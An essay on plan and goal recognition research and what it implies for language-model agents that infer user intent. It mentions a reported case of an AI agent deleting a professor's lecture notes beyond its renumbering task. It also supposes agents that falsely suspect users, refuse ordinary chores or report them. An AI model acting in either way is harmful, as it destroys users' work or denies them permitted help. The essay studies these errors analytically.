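# Confident Misattribution of User Intent: Lessons from Plan Recognition for Language-Model Agents

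## Inferring a goal from what someone does or asks

Plan recognition is the study of how a system can infer a person's goal, and their plan for reaching it, from what they do or say. The name goes back to a 1978 paper by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, and researchers have since worked on the problem for stories, conversations, help systems, tutoring software and network intrusions. The problem has become practical again with language-model agents, which are language models that carry out a user's request in several steps, using tools such as a file system or an email account. These agents seldom get a complete statement of what the user wants and have to act on a sentence or two.

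Suppose a user at a company tells such an agent to "clear out the old reports before the audit". The agent can read and change a shared folder of quarterly reports going back several years, most of them in more than one version. At least three goals could explain the request. The user may want to move superseded drafts to an archive, so that the auditors find only the final versions. The user may want the old files permanently deleted, perhaps because company rules say to keep reports for exactly three years. Or the user may want to get rid of something before the auditors see it.

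Acting on any of these goals does damage if the user meant another. If the agent archives files that the user wanted to delete, the company still holds records it should have destroyed, and the user believes they are gone. If the agent deletes files that the user wanted to archive, the company loses records that auditors may ask for. An agent can also delete files by mistake without misreading the user's goal. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reported a case in which the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes, then apologized and said it had been careless. If the agent wrongly concludes that the user wants to conceal something, it refuses an ordinary chore and treats an innocent person as a suspect, and it might even report them. But an agent that never considers concealment will sometimes help to destroy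 evidence.

### What the system has to infer

In plan recognition, the user is called the actor, and the system that infers the user's goal is called the recogniser. The candidate goals that the recogniser considers are its hypothesis set. In the audit case, the agent is the recogniser, and it also acts on what it infers. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, knew of no earlier system that could properly handle a recogniser that intervenes and then continues to observe.

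The 1978 definition required inferring the actor's goal and arranging the actor's steps into a plan that leads to it. According to *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026), researchers later found that they had been using one name for at least three problems. Activity recognition labels noisy sensor data, for instance by dividing a football video into passes and throw-ins. Goal recognition identifies what the actor is trying to achieve. Plan recognition also recovers the plan's structure, including the steps still to come.

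Researchers often use "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeably. Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, point out that *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), one of the field's best-known papers, is about recognising goals. They argue for keeping the terms apart because identifying a plan also identifies its goal, but the reverse isn't always true. In the audit request, for example, an agent can correctly infer that the user wants the drafts in an archive and still put them somewhere the auditors don't have permission to look.

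Mirsky and colleagues advise against using a third term, "intent recognition", because people mean different things by it, such as a commitment to carrying out a plan or what the senior officer wanted to happen. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* notes that it is also the usual term for working out from a sentence what a person wants, so "goal" is the safer word.

The standard formal problem turns planning around. A planner receives a goal and looks for a plan; a recogniser receives part of a plan and looks for the goal. Meneguzzi and Pereira, in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, write a goal recognition task as a tuple of four parts:

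⟨Ξ, s₀, 𝒢, Ω⟩

Ξ is the domain, a description of which actions are possible and what each one changes. In the audit case, it would specify that moving a file leaves a copy and that permanent deletion does not. The initial state s₀ is how things stand at the start, including which files are in the folder, which versions are final, and when the auditors arrive. 𝒢 is the hypothesis set, here the three readings. Ω is the sequence of observations, which contains the user's sentence and could also include the user opening the company's retention policy an hour earlier. The definition is deliberately open about what counts as a solution. Some methods return one goal, some return a set of goals, and some return a probability for each goal.

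The tuple does not specify where 𝒢 comes from. In research problems, the experimenter usually writes the list of goals, and Meneguzzi and Pereira observe that most tasks assume it includes at least one correct goal. This is a closed-world assumption. An agent asked to clear out some reports gets no such list. It has to come up with the candidate goals itself, so the correct one may be missing.

Plan recognition research also makes other assumptions that may not hold for real users. Masters and Vered found that, unless a paper says otherwise, the actor is assumed to have a single goal, never change it, and share the recogniser's model of the world. A real user might have two goals, such as archiving the drafts and deleting the expired files, might drop the second after talking to the finance department, and might not know that the folder has no backups.

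### Watching someone, and being told

How much an observation reveals about an actor's goal depends on how the actor behaves towards the recogniser. In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished two cases, using terms that are still in use. In keyhole recognition, the recogniser watches an actor who behaves as if unobserved. In intended recognition, the actor acts or speaks in order to be understood. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) describes such an actor as deliberately structuring his activities to make his intentions clear. Later writers added deceptive recognition, also called adversarial or obstructed recognition, in which the actor hides the goal or feigns a different one.

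A request to an agent is, on its face, intended recognition, because the user chose the words for the agent to read. The agent can therefore draw inferences that it could not draw from only watching the user. People usually have a reason for mentioning an audit, so the audit probably bears on which reports count as old or what should happen to them.

Two things complicate that answer. First, much of what the agent can use besides the sentence is keyhole evidence. The user did not open the retention policy in order to tell the agent anything, and moving files about looks much the same whatever larger task it belongs to. Second, the kind of recognition depends on which candidate goal is the right one. A user who wants a tidy archive is honestly trying to say so, while a user who wants to hide something may have kept the sentence bland on purpose. The agent cannot first decide whether the user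 is cooperating and then infer the goal, because whether the user is cooperating depends partly on the goal. Masters and Vered make a related point. They define all three types of recognition by what the recogniser takes the actor to be doing, and on their account a recogniser that always assumes the keyhole case is naïve.

Suspicion by default is no better. In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe one approach to detecting adversaries that looks for behaviour already known to be suspect, such as leaving a suitcase behind in a crowded place. A list of such behaviours could include deleting files shortly before an audit, which would flag some people who are destroying evidence but also everyone who is just tidying up.

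Most of the field's methods were not built to interpret requests. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that the vast majority assume the keyhole case, and *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) still covers only actors whom the observer does not affect, leaving aware actors to future work. Meneguzzi and Pereira explain that under the keyhole assumption the recogniser does not have to consider whether an action is meant to help or to mislead, but they add that the assumption has left many leading algorithms open to misdirection. For a language-model agent, a keyhole method also makes no use of the fact that the user is trying to be understood and is there to answer a question.

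### Why the evidence never proves the goal

A recogniser cannot deduce that a plan is under way, even from seeing every step of it. Kautz shows this with a bank robbery. Suppose robbing a bank consists of getting a gun and going to a bank, and someone does both. The gun may be for a hunting trip, and the person may be stopping on the way to cash a cheque. The plan implies the steps, but deduction does not allow the recogniser to reverse that implication. In the same way, someone who removes old reports before an audit is not necessarily hiding evidence, even though hiding evidence may well involve removing them.

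Abduction is the reasoning that leads from observations to a goal. It starts with a fact and arrives at a possible explanation. Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce used the term for forming hypotheses. Most philosophers now use it for a later stage, comparing the available hypotheses and accepting the one that best explains the facts. An agent has to do both, first finding possible interpretations and then choosing among them.

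According to Goldman and colleagues, Charniak was the first to argue that plan recognition is best understood as abduction. Understanding speech may also be abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) reports the view that decoding an utterance means inferring the best explanation of why the speaker said it in that context. On that view, an agent reading a request and an observer watching someone unnoticed make the same kind of inference from different evidence.

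Abduction also differs from deduction in that a new fact can overturn a conclusion even if all the old facts remain true. In the encyclopedia's example, Tim and Harry fell out badly and then went jogging together, so the natural conclusion is that they have made up. That conclusion no longer looks safe once we learn that they are former business partners with money matters to settle. Likewise, concealment might seem the best explanation for the audit request until the agent reads a company-wide email telling staff to delete reports more than three years old by Friday. An agent therefore needs to be able to retract any conclusion it draws about a user's goal.

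### Putting numbers on the readings

"Best explanation" is vague, and probability is the usual way to sharpen it. Three quantities matter. The prior is the probability of a goal before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that goal is the true one. The posterior is the probability of the goal once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them, and Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, write it for a goal G and observations O as

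P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

where α is whatever number makes the posteriors add up to one.

Imagine 1,000 users who are about to ask an agent to do something about old reports before an audit. The figures below are invented.

| Goal | Users with this goal (prior) | Share who would use these words (likelihood) | Users who say them | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive drafts | 600 | 10% | 60 | 42% |
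| Delete old files | 380 | 20% | 76 | 54% |
| Hide evidence | 20 | 30% | 6 | 4% |

In all, 142 users say "clear out the old reports before the audit", and the posterior probability of each goal is the share of those 142 who have it. Archiving was the most likely goal at the start, but deletion overtakes it because people who want deletion are twice as likely to say "clear out" as people who want archiving.

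Concealment has the highest likelihood of the three goals, but its posterior probability is only 4 per cent. An agent that considered only how well each goal fits the words would pick concealment and wrongly accuse the user about 24 times out of 25. An agent that assumed equal priors would make the same accusation, because concealment would come out at 50 per cent, ahead of deletion at 33 and archiving at 17. Equal priors are a common simplification in goal recognition research, and Ramírez and Geffner used them in their experiments. The simplification may be harmless when the candidate goals are squares on a grid, but when one of them is a crime, the prior is most of what protects the user from a false accusation.

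The prior should also depend on context. Goldman and colleagues imagine a space station where opening a panel and starting a generator could be the first steps in a plan to get more power or more oxygen. If the operator has just noticed a drop in oxygen, the oxygen plan is the better explanation, although the actions are the same.

The likelihoods are no more certain than the priors. Someone with something to hide might avoid mentioning the audit. If the chance that such a person would mention it is 5 per cent rather than 30, the posterior probability of concealment drops below 1 per cent.

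Checking a figure of 54 per cent takes many requests, because a single user either wanted deletion or did not. A recogniser is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the goals turn out to be right, so about 54 of every 100 goals it rates at 54 per cent are correct.

### Three different mistakes

An agent can reason well and still choose the wrong goal. Suppose it arrives at the posteriors in the table and picks deletion as the most likely goal. If the figures are sound, 42 of every 100 users who make this request want an archive instead, and another 4 want to conceal something. A better reasoner with the same evidence would guess no more accurately. Whether a 54 per cent chance of being right is enough to start deleting files is a separate question, which depends on the consequences of a wrong guess.

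Overconfidence is a different fault. An agent that treats deletion as 95 per cent certain on this evidence has misjudged the evidence, even when the user did want deletion and the error goes unnoticed. People are prone to similar errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate how likely it was, and others in which people grossly overrated simple explanations relative to complicated ones. Confident misattribution occurs when an agent assigns a user the wrong goal with more confidence than the evidence supports.

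The agent may also never have considered the right goal. Suppose that by "old reports" the user meant automatic jobs that still email out last year's figures, and wanted them switched off. All three readings in the table are about files in a folder, so none is correct. The posteriors still add up to 100 per cent, because Bayes' rule divides all the belief among the goals on the list. The agent may therefore choose what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". More evidence of the same kind may not help, because it shifts belief from one wrong goal to another and can leave the agent more confident than before.

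Adding a fourth goal, "something else", would make the list cover every possibility, but according to the encyclopedia this gives little assurance in general, because the hypothesis that the others are all false makes no definite predictions. To fill in the new row of the table, someone would have to estimate how likely a user is to say "clear out the old reports before the audit" when the user wants something the agent has not thought of.

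## From one best story to every simplest plan (1978–1991)

The first plan recognisers inferred goals from a few observed actions without calculating probabilities. The earliest method was to pick one plan and change it when an observation did not fit. Schmidt and Sridharan (1977) named this method in the title of *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm*. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a system built on a psychological theory of how people understand others' actions.

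### One hypothesis at a time

*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (Kautz, 1987) describes the experiments that the theory drew on. Researchers gave subjects simple descriptions of one person's actions, stopping at various points to ask them to summarise events so far, explain what the person was trying to do, or predict what would come next. The subjects often included actions they expected but had not been told about, but they did not list alternative plans. When they lacked details, they gave a single vaguer answer, such as "John is getting something to eat" (an example from *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, Blaylock, 2001). If later actions contradicted that answer, they proposed a new one.

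A request for a summary invites a single answer, so the experiments may be better evidence of how people report their beliefs than of how many possibilities they have in mind. The vague answers also involve less commitment than they seem to, since "getting something to eat" covers cooking, ordering and taking something from the fridge.

BELIEVER copied this behaviour. Once it had the setting of a story, it retrieved one plan from memory and compared each new action with the actions that plan predicted. A mismatch set off "critics", pieces of code that revised the plan to allow for errors and accidents. The revision process was supposed to generate several revisions, check them and select one. But Blaylock notes that the team never defined or implemented the checking and selection steps, where the program would have had to choose between plans that fit equally well.

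A recogniser of this kind reconsiders only when it finds evidence against its hypothesis. Suppose an agent in the audit case concludes that the user wants permanent deletion, then opens the folder and finds reports that are five years old. Their age fits the hypothesis, so the agent carries on, although old reports would fit archiving just as well.

### Preferring one reading of a request

Dialogue researchers had a harder version of the problem, because the same words can serve different plans. Blaylock gives the example of asking a robot "Do you have a watch?" Someone who has just glanced at their bare wrist wants the time. Someone arguing with a friend about what watches robots wear wants to know the make. Someone trapped in a burning room and collecting parts for an escape device wants to know whether there is a watch to use.

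Allen and Perrault's system of 1980 connected an utterance to a goal through a chain of plausible inferences. One rule was that a speaker who wants an action's precondition to be true may want the action. Another was that a speaker who wants a result may want an action that produces it. These rules led to many possible goals, so the system rated each chain numerically and extended the best-rated chains first.

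Kautz lists several of the rating rules. A chain lost points if it included an action whose preconditions were false at the time. It also lost points for ambiguity, when very many rules applied to its last step. It gained points if the things mentioned in the utterance matched things in a goal the system already expected.

The penalty makes sense for intended recognition, because a speaker who wants to be understood should choose words that lead to the goal by an obvious route. But the speaker may misjudge what is obvious. The user who wrote "clear out the old reports" may have discussed archiving that morning without the agent knowing. As Kautz points out, Allen also did not ground the rules in probability or any other theory. A higher rating put one reading ahead of another without indicating how likely either was.

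Carberry and others extended this work from single utterances to whole conversations. Carberry's system advised college students on courses and degrees. A recogniser can also favour linking each new step in a conversation to the plan the person was most recently pursuing, and Kautz found some version of this preference in every earlier plan recognition system. If a student has been asking about an economics degree and then asks about a statistics course, such a system would treat the course as part of the degree. That is usually a good guess, but the student may be interested in statistics for other reasons.

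Designers disagreed about what a system should do when such preferences left several possible plans. Litman's dialogue system stopped inferring and waited for the person to say more. Genesereth's adviser for MACSYMA, a program for symbolic algebra, asked the user. Charniak's story-understanding system had to choose one plan. Kautz thought that work like Allen's and Charniak's set out which inferences were possible but gave little or no reason for accepting one over another.

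### A library of plans, assumed complete

Kautz wanted a theory that specified which conclusions the evidence justified. If several plans could explain the observations, his recogniser inferred only what all the simplest ones had in common.

The recogniser's knowledge is an event hierarchy, a library of types of event with two kinds of link. Abstraction links connect a specific type to a more general one, as making spaghetti is a way of making noodles. Decomposition links connect an event to its steps, as making a pasta dish involves making noodles, making sauce and boiling the noodles. At the top are End events, which are not steps in anything else. Recognising a plan means describing the End events that account for what the recogniser has seen. The library for the bank robbery example has four:

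| End event | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cash a cheque | Go to a bank |

Since deduction alone cannot run backwards from the gun to the robbery, Kautz adds closed-world assumptions, which here treat the library as complete.

Exhaustiveness means that the known ways of doing something are the only ways. If the library's only sauces are Alfredo, pesto and marinara, a cook making a sauce that isn't Alfredo or pesto must be making marinara. Disjointness means that one event cannot be of two types unless the library contains something that is both. Making a pasta dish therefore cannot also be making a meat dish unless the library includes a dish such as meat ravioli.

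The component/use assumption does most of the work. Every event that is not an End event must be a step in some plan in the library. For the gun, it reads

∀x . GetGun(x) ⊃ [∃y . Hunt(y) ∧ x = s₁(y)] ∨ [∃y . RobBank(y) ∧ x = s₁(y)]

where s₁(y) is the first listed step of y. In words, whenever someone gets a gun, it is a step in a hunt or in a bank robbery.

Logicians use "model" for a complete situation in which a set of statements is true. Kautz calls a model a covering model if every event in it is either an End event or part of one. If the only observation is that someone got a gun, there are essentially two covering models. In one, the person hunts and so also goes to the woods. In the other, the person robs a bank and so also goes to the bank. The recogniser may infer whatever is true in every covering model, which here is that the person is hunting or robbing a bank.

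### How two errands become a robbery

The next observation is that the same person went to a bank. The component/use assumption gives two explanations for the trip, cashing a cheque and robbing the bank. Robbery still does not follow, because the person could have got the gun to hunt and gone to the bank to cash a cheque.

Kautz therefore adds a preference for simplicity. A minimum cover is a covering model with as few End events as possible. The recogniser tries the assumption that there are no End events, then that there is at most one, then at most two, and stops at the first that is consistent with everything it knows. Here one is enough:

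∀x,y . End(x) ∧ End(y) ⊃ x = y

Robbery now follows by ordinary deduction:

1. The gun is a step in some event, which is either a hunt or a robbery.
2. The trip is a step in some event, which is either cashing a cheque or a robbery.
3. Hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque are all End events, and there is at most one End event, so the gun and the trip belong to the same event.
4. By disjointness, that event has only one of these types. Robbery is the only type that can include both the gun and the trip, so the person is robbing a bank.

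If the recogniser's input also includes the fact that the person is not robbing a bank, assuming a single End event leads to a contradiction. The recogniser then assumes two events, and the only pair that fits is hunting and cashing a cheque.

### What the disjunction gets right

If the library is complete, "hunting or robbing a bank" is the strongest conclusion the gun supports. If the person bought the gun to sell it, the conclusion is false, even though the logic is faultless. Kautz recommends the theory for fields where someone can list in advance all the ways of achieving a goal.

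A conclusion can be useful even when it leaves the exact plan open. In one of Kautz's examples, an observer learns that a cook is making either spaghetti or fettuccine. Either way, the cook is making a pasta dish and will need boiling water, so the observer can help by fetching a pot.

The method can also identify one of a user's goals while leaving another open. In one example, a user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat", and then deletes "foo". Kautz's recogniser concludes that the user is renaming "foo" as "bar" in a roundabout way, and could suggest the command that does it in one step. The copy of "jack" might be the start of another renaming or a backup made before editing. The recogniser keeps both possibilities because nothing the user has done yet favours either.

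### Where the certainty comes from

The step from "hunting or robbing a bank" to "robbing a bank" is much less secure. The trip to the bank is evidence of robbery, but someone cashing a cheque would make the same trip. The assumption that one person is doing only one thing rules out a hunter who is also cashing a cheque. The recogniser then reports the robbery as a deduction, without marking it as a guess.

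Schmidt, one of BELIEVER's creators, had recognized this danger in *Understanding Human Action*. A person may do one thing that makes a second possible, and then do the second, without having done the first for that purpose. He wrote that "our jails would be much fuller" if the sequence were enough to establish intent.

An agent in the audit case could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it notices that the user looked up how long deleted files stay recoverable, and an hour later it receives the request to clear out old reports. A single plan to destroy evidence explains both, while the innocent explanation needs two plans, perhaps recovering a lost spreadsheet and tidying a folder. A recogniser that prefers fewer plans would therefore infer that the user plans to destroy evidence.

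Kautz justified the preference for fewer plans as a form of Occam's razor. A doctor who sees jaundice and pallor likewise looks first for one disease that causes both. Kautz also connected the preference to probability, since a smaller set of plans is always more likely than a larger one if all plans are equally likely beforehand and independent of one another. If each plan has a prior probability of 1 in 100, a given pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

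Those conditions fail in Kautz's own example. Bank robberies are far rarer than hunting trips or visits to cash a cheque, and later probabilistic recognisers could take that into account. Kautz acknowledges that a major strength of the probabilistic approach over his own is that it can express that some plans are likelier than others. He writes that his theory is "simply too weak" in some domains because the recogniser needs to know the most likely plan, and he expected that someone could extend it with quantitative measures. The assumption of few plans is also doubtful for computer users, since he observes that they often work on several tasks in one session and jump between them.

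With minimum covers, the recogniser can at least withdraw a conclusion when new evidence arrives. In Kautz's example, Leo needs cash, takes out his shotgun and goes to the bank, and the recogniser concludes that he plans to rob it. Later that day someone sees him in the woods. No single plan in the library includes the gun, the bank and the woods, so the recogniser has to allow two plans. It then withdraws the robbery conclusion, because Leo may have cashed a cheque and gone hunting.

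That seems to me the right response, but Kautz treated it as a defect.

He argued that readers go on thinking the story is about a robbery, and that the number of ways to group observations into plans can grow exponentially once the recogniser allows more than one plan. He devised an incremental version in which the recogniser "believes forever the consequences of that evidence", so it keeps the robbery conclusion even after the sighting in the woods.

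The incremental version may well describe how people read stories, and it fits what BELIEVER's designers found. Its conclusion also depends on the order of events. If someone had seen Leo with the gun in the woods before he went to the bank, the recogniser would have concluded that he was hunting, and the trip to the bank could have been either to cash a cheque or to rob it.

### Plans that rest on mistakes

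All these conclusions also depend on the actor knowing what the recogniser knows. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) describes how designers usually assume that everyone's planning knowledge is valid and complete, so that one library of plans can serve for all. Martha Pollack had challenged this assumption in 1986 with a model of plan inference that separates the actor's beliefs from the recogniser's. People sometimes act on false beliefs, and a recogniser that knows only correct plans will then either find no explanation for their actions or find the wrong one.

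Suppose the user in the audit case wrongly believes that the shared folder has backups and asks the agent to delete the superseded drafts permanently. The agent knows there are no backups. In a library of correct plans, people delete the only copy of a file when they want it gone for good, so the agent concludes that this user does too. It has mistaken someone tidying a folder for someone who wants to destroy records. If the user had been told there were no backups, they could have corrected the agent.

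Some designers did allow for mistakes. Genesereth's library for the MACSYMA adviser included common errors as well as common plans. Kautz suggests adding an End event called Error, with a version for each observable action, so that the recogniser can explain any action as a mistake. But because an error counts as one more End event, the recogniser would still explain the gun and the bank as one robbery rather than as cashing a cheque and a mistake.

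The Error event also does not fit the user who believes the backups exist, because the deletion was deliberate and sensible given that belief. To recognise the plan, the agent would have to represent the user's belief separately from its own knowledge of the folder, and Kautz notes that his framework does not explicitly represent beliefs or goals.

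## Putting probabilities on competing explanations (1989–2009)

Kautz's recogniser infers that someone who gets a gun and goes to a bank is robbing it, because one plan that explains both actions is simpler than two separate plans. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, Charniak and Goldman (1991) proposed that a recogniser look for the most probable plans instead.

The gun and the bank then look quite different. Suppose that on a given day one person in a million robs a bank, 1 in 100 goes hunting and 1 in 20 cashes a cheque, and that hunting and cashing cheques are independent. These figures are invented. Suppose too that people carry out every step of their plans, so that either explanation would produce both observations. Only the priors then separate the two:

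- Robbing a bank: 0.000001
- Hunting and cashing a cheque: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

The explanation with two innocent plans is 500 times as likely as the one with a single criminal plan. In a city of a million people, an observer who preferred the criminal explanation would accuse about 501 people that day and be right about one.

The priors could be badly wrong without changing which explanation is more likely. Robbery would have to be 500 times more common, at one person in 2,000, for the two to be equally likely. New evidence could also make them equally likely, for instance if the person put on a mask and robbers were 500 times more likely to do so than hunters cashing a cheque. The assumption that hunting and cashing a cheque are independent is less secure. If every hunter stopped for cash first, the ratio would rise to 10,000 to 1, and if the banks closed on the days when people hunt,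 it would fall.

### Finding the explanations before weighing them

This calculation started with two explanations already given. Charniak and Goldman distinguished constructing the possible plans from selecting the best one, and their formal model covers only selection. Their program, Wimp3, had to do both. It read very short stories in English and built a Bayesian network for each. A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements that may be true or false, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each statement given its causes. In Wimp3's networks, the characters' plans were at the top and the words of the story were at the bottom.

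Goldman and Charniak (1990), in *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks*, describe how the program handled "Jack went to the liquor-store":

1. A parser reads one word and works out its grammatical relation to the others.
2. Rules add whatever might explain the word. For "liquor-store", they add a liquor store.
3. The program recalculates the probabilities in the part of the network that the new statements affect.
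4. It drops statements that have become too improbable and looks for explanations of the rest. The liquor store survives, so the program adds a plan to buy liquor there and returns to step 3. When it has nothing more to add, it reads the next word.

This keeps the network small. "Went" can mean "died", but not in a sentence about going to a shop, so the program never builds explanations for Jack's death. At step 4 it can also treat an overwhelmingly probable statement as true, which makes later calculations easier but discards any remaining doubt. Goldman and Charniak admitted they had not worked this part out. The program decides whether to accept a statement based on its probability after a fixed time.

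Wimp3 found candidate plans by marker passing. The program stored concepts in a network of links, marked a concept from the story, and spread the mark to neighbouring concepts. A mark that started at "supermarket" and another that started at "go" would meet at "supermarket shopping", which became a candidate plan. Most paths found this way were useless, and in earlier systems about one in ten was good. Carroll and Charniak (1991), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition*, therefore gave each path a running score, based partly on the priors, and stopped following it once the score fell below a threshold.

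On 25 test stories, the search returned 747 paths. Further filters reduced these to 68 that needed a full evaluation, and 64 of those passed, meaning the evidence had made the suggested plans at least 1,000 times more probable. Early filtering saved a lot of time, since evaluating networks took about 90 per cent of the program's running time.

But these figures cover only the candidates that survived. The cut-off removed candidates during the search, so Carroll and Charniak could not count them or tell how often the right plan was among them. They could guarantee that it kept every path scoring above the threshold, but an unusual plan may score below the threshold and still be the right one.

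Suppose the agent in the audit case gives a 2 per cent probability to the reading that "old reports" means automatic emails the user wants switched off, and drops every reading below 5 per cent. The user then adds that people keep complaining about their inboxes, a remark 50 times more likely under the email reading than under the others. If the agent had kept all the readings, the remark would raise the email reading to about 50 per cent. Because the agent dropped it, its probability stays at zero, and only a new search for explanations could bring it back.

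### A rope in the closet

Some facts support a stronger conclusion in a story than in life. Charniak and Goldman (1989), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, give the example of Jack, who wants to kill himself and has a rope in the closet. They expect a reader to put the chance that Jack will hang himself above 20 per cent. Someone who knew the same two facts about a friend would put it much lower, since the friend probably has other means available. The difference disappears if Jack goes and gets a rope, because that is strong evidence in life too. Only the extra weight that readers give to an object's mere presence needs explaining.

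Charniak and Goldman wanted one theory for both cases. In their system, a plan has slots for the things it uses. A hanging, for example, has a slot for a rope. To connect the rope in the closet with a hanging, the recogniser has to suppose that the rope in the closet and the rope in the slot are the same object. The prior probability that any two things are the same is a constant, which they call E.

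In a world of 10²⁰ things, E would be about 10⁻²⁰, too small for any object ever to count as part of a plan. A companion paper, *A Semantics for Probabilistic Quantifier-Free First-Order Languages* (1989), argued that the probabilities become reasonable once the system takes into account that an observer sees things close together in space and time, since a house, for example, contains far fewer things than the world does.

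Write H for the statement that Jack's plan uses a rope, and R for the statement that the thing in the closet is a rope. The calculation needs three facts:

- If the thing in the closet is the thing in the plan, and the plan uses a rope, then R is certain.
- If they are the same thing and the plan does not use a rope, then R is false.
- If they are different things, the plan makes no difference, and R has its ordinary probability P(R).

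When all the probabilities are small, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | R) / P(H) ≈ 1 + E / P(R)

If E equals P(R), the ratio is 2, so seeing the rope doubles the probability that the plan uses one. Charniak and Goldman suppose that one killing in a thousand is a hanging, so the rope would raise that only to two in a thousand. To reach the reader's 20 per cent, E would have to be more than 200 times P(R). If E is far below P(R), the rope is most likely there by coincidence and changes almost nothing. The formula also explains why common objects are weak evidence of a plan, even in a story. P(R) is much higher for a leaf than for a rope, so a leaf in the garden hardly raises the probability of any plan that uses leaves.

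E therefore works like a knob, with a low setting for life and a high one for stories. But the knob does not explain why stories need a different setting. Charniak and Goldman's explanation is that a storyteller has to choose what to mention. They assume that objects with a part in a plan already under discussion are k times likelier to be mentioned than objects in general:

P(mention | role in plan) / P(mention) = k

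Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(role in plan | mention) / P(role in plan) = k

The mention itself makes it k times more probable that the object has a role. Suppose a house contains 1,000 objects, four of which matter to the plot, and the author mentions ten objects, including two of those four. An object that matters has a 50 per cent chance of being mentioned, compared with 1 per cent for objects in general, so k is 50. A mention therefore raises the probability that an object matters from 0.4 per cent to 20 per cent.

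The reader and the friend both know that there is a rope in the closet, but the reader has the further evidence that somebody chose to mention it, out of all the things in the house. Charniak and Goldman did not claim to have a theory of why authors mention things, and they guessed that k was very large without measuring it. They also thought that a similar rule would cover facts other than objects. For example, if a story says that Jack takes Mary to a restaurant and the menu is in French, a reader wonders whether they will be able to order, although people in real restaurants usually manage.

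A user's request resembles a story in this respect, so the mention of the audit probably matters. But it matters on all three readings, because the audit could be a deadline for tidying, a reason to apply the retention rules, or something to hide from. If the mention raises the probability of each reading by the same factor, their relative probabilities do not change. An agent that treats the mention as a sign of concealment in particular has wrongly assumed that a relevant detail must be incriminating.

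The files in the folder are more like the friend's rope. An old email about a dispute with the auditors may have sat there for years. The bolder inference would be a mistake here, and a language model might make it because it was trained on text that people wrote for readers.

### Following the actor step by step

A network of plans and objects leaves out the order in which a person carries out the steps. In 1999, Goldman and colleagues had the recogniser simulate the actor instead. The simulated actor adopts one or more goals and chooses a method for each. Those choices determine a pending set, the actions that the actor could take next. When the actor takes one, it is removed from the set, and any actions that had to wait for it are added. The recogniser works out which combinations of goals, methods and actions chosen from the set could have produced the observed actions, and how probable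 each combination is.

Suppose a space station operator opens the panel, an action that could serve a power goal or an oxygen goal, and then checks the temperature. If the operator never checks the temperature for its own sake, the model assigns a probability of 100 per cent to the goal of raising the temperature and 66 per cent each to the power and oxygen goals. These probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent because the operator may have several goals at once.

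We can be certain about the temperature only under that first assumption. Operators with nothing else to do often glance at their instruments, and if the model allows for this, the observation no longer proves anything. Goldman and colleagues point out that this matters for a system that might step in to help.

Simulating the actor also changes the odds in the gun-and-bank case. Suppose that a robber has to get the gun before going to the bank, and that the actor is equally likely to pick any pending action. A robber is then certain to follow the observed order. Someone who plans to hunt and to cash a cheque could start with either errand, so the chance of getting the gun first is one half. With the gun in hand, this person could go to the woods or to the bank, so the chance of going to the bank next is also one half. The observed order therefore has a probability of one quarter under the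 innocent explanation, and the odds in favour of that explanation fall from 500 to 1 to 125 to 1. The order of events is some evidence for robbery, but the innocent explanation is still far more likely.

The recogniser may also act itself. In one of the 1999 examples, an action *a* fits two plans, *p* and *q*, and the model gives each a probability of 67 per cent. If the actor then does *b*, which belongs only to *p*, *p* becomes certain and *q* falls to 33 per cent. If the recogniser does *b* on the actor's behalf, both stay at 67 per cent, because the recogniser's own action is not evidence of what the actor wants. Likewise, an agent that starts deleting reports should not later treat the half-empty folder as a sign that the user wanted them deleted.

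### What the actor has not done

Simulation also allows a recogniser to learn from actions that do not happen. Goldman and colleagues argued that earlier systems could not represent an action that had not happened yet, and could only leave it out or encode that it would never occur.

Suppose the operator opens the panel and starts the generator. Power and oxygen are equally good explanations, but the oxygen plan has one more step, starting the oxygen generator. The operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat.

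| Latest action | Power | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Start the generator | 64% | 64% |
| Check the temperature | 74% | 48% |
| Turn up the thermostat | 83% | 31% |

The last two actions have nothing to do with power or oxygen, but they count against the oxygen plan because an operator who wanted oxygen could have started the oxygen generator at either point instead. That operator had two actions pending each time, so the chance of passing over the oxygen generator was one half at each step. An operator who wanted only power had just the temperature task left. The odds of power alone against oxygen alone therefore double with each step, from even to 2 to 1 and then 4 to 1, and the published probabilities match these odds exactly.

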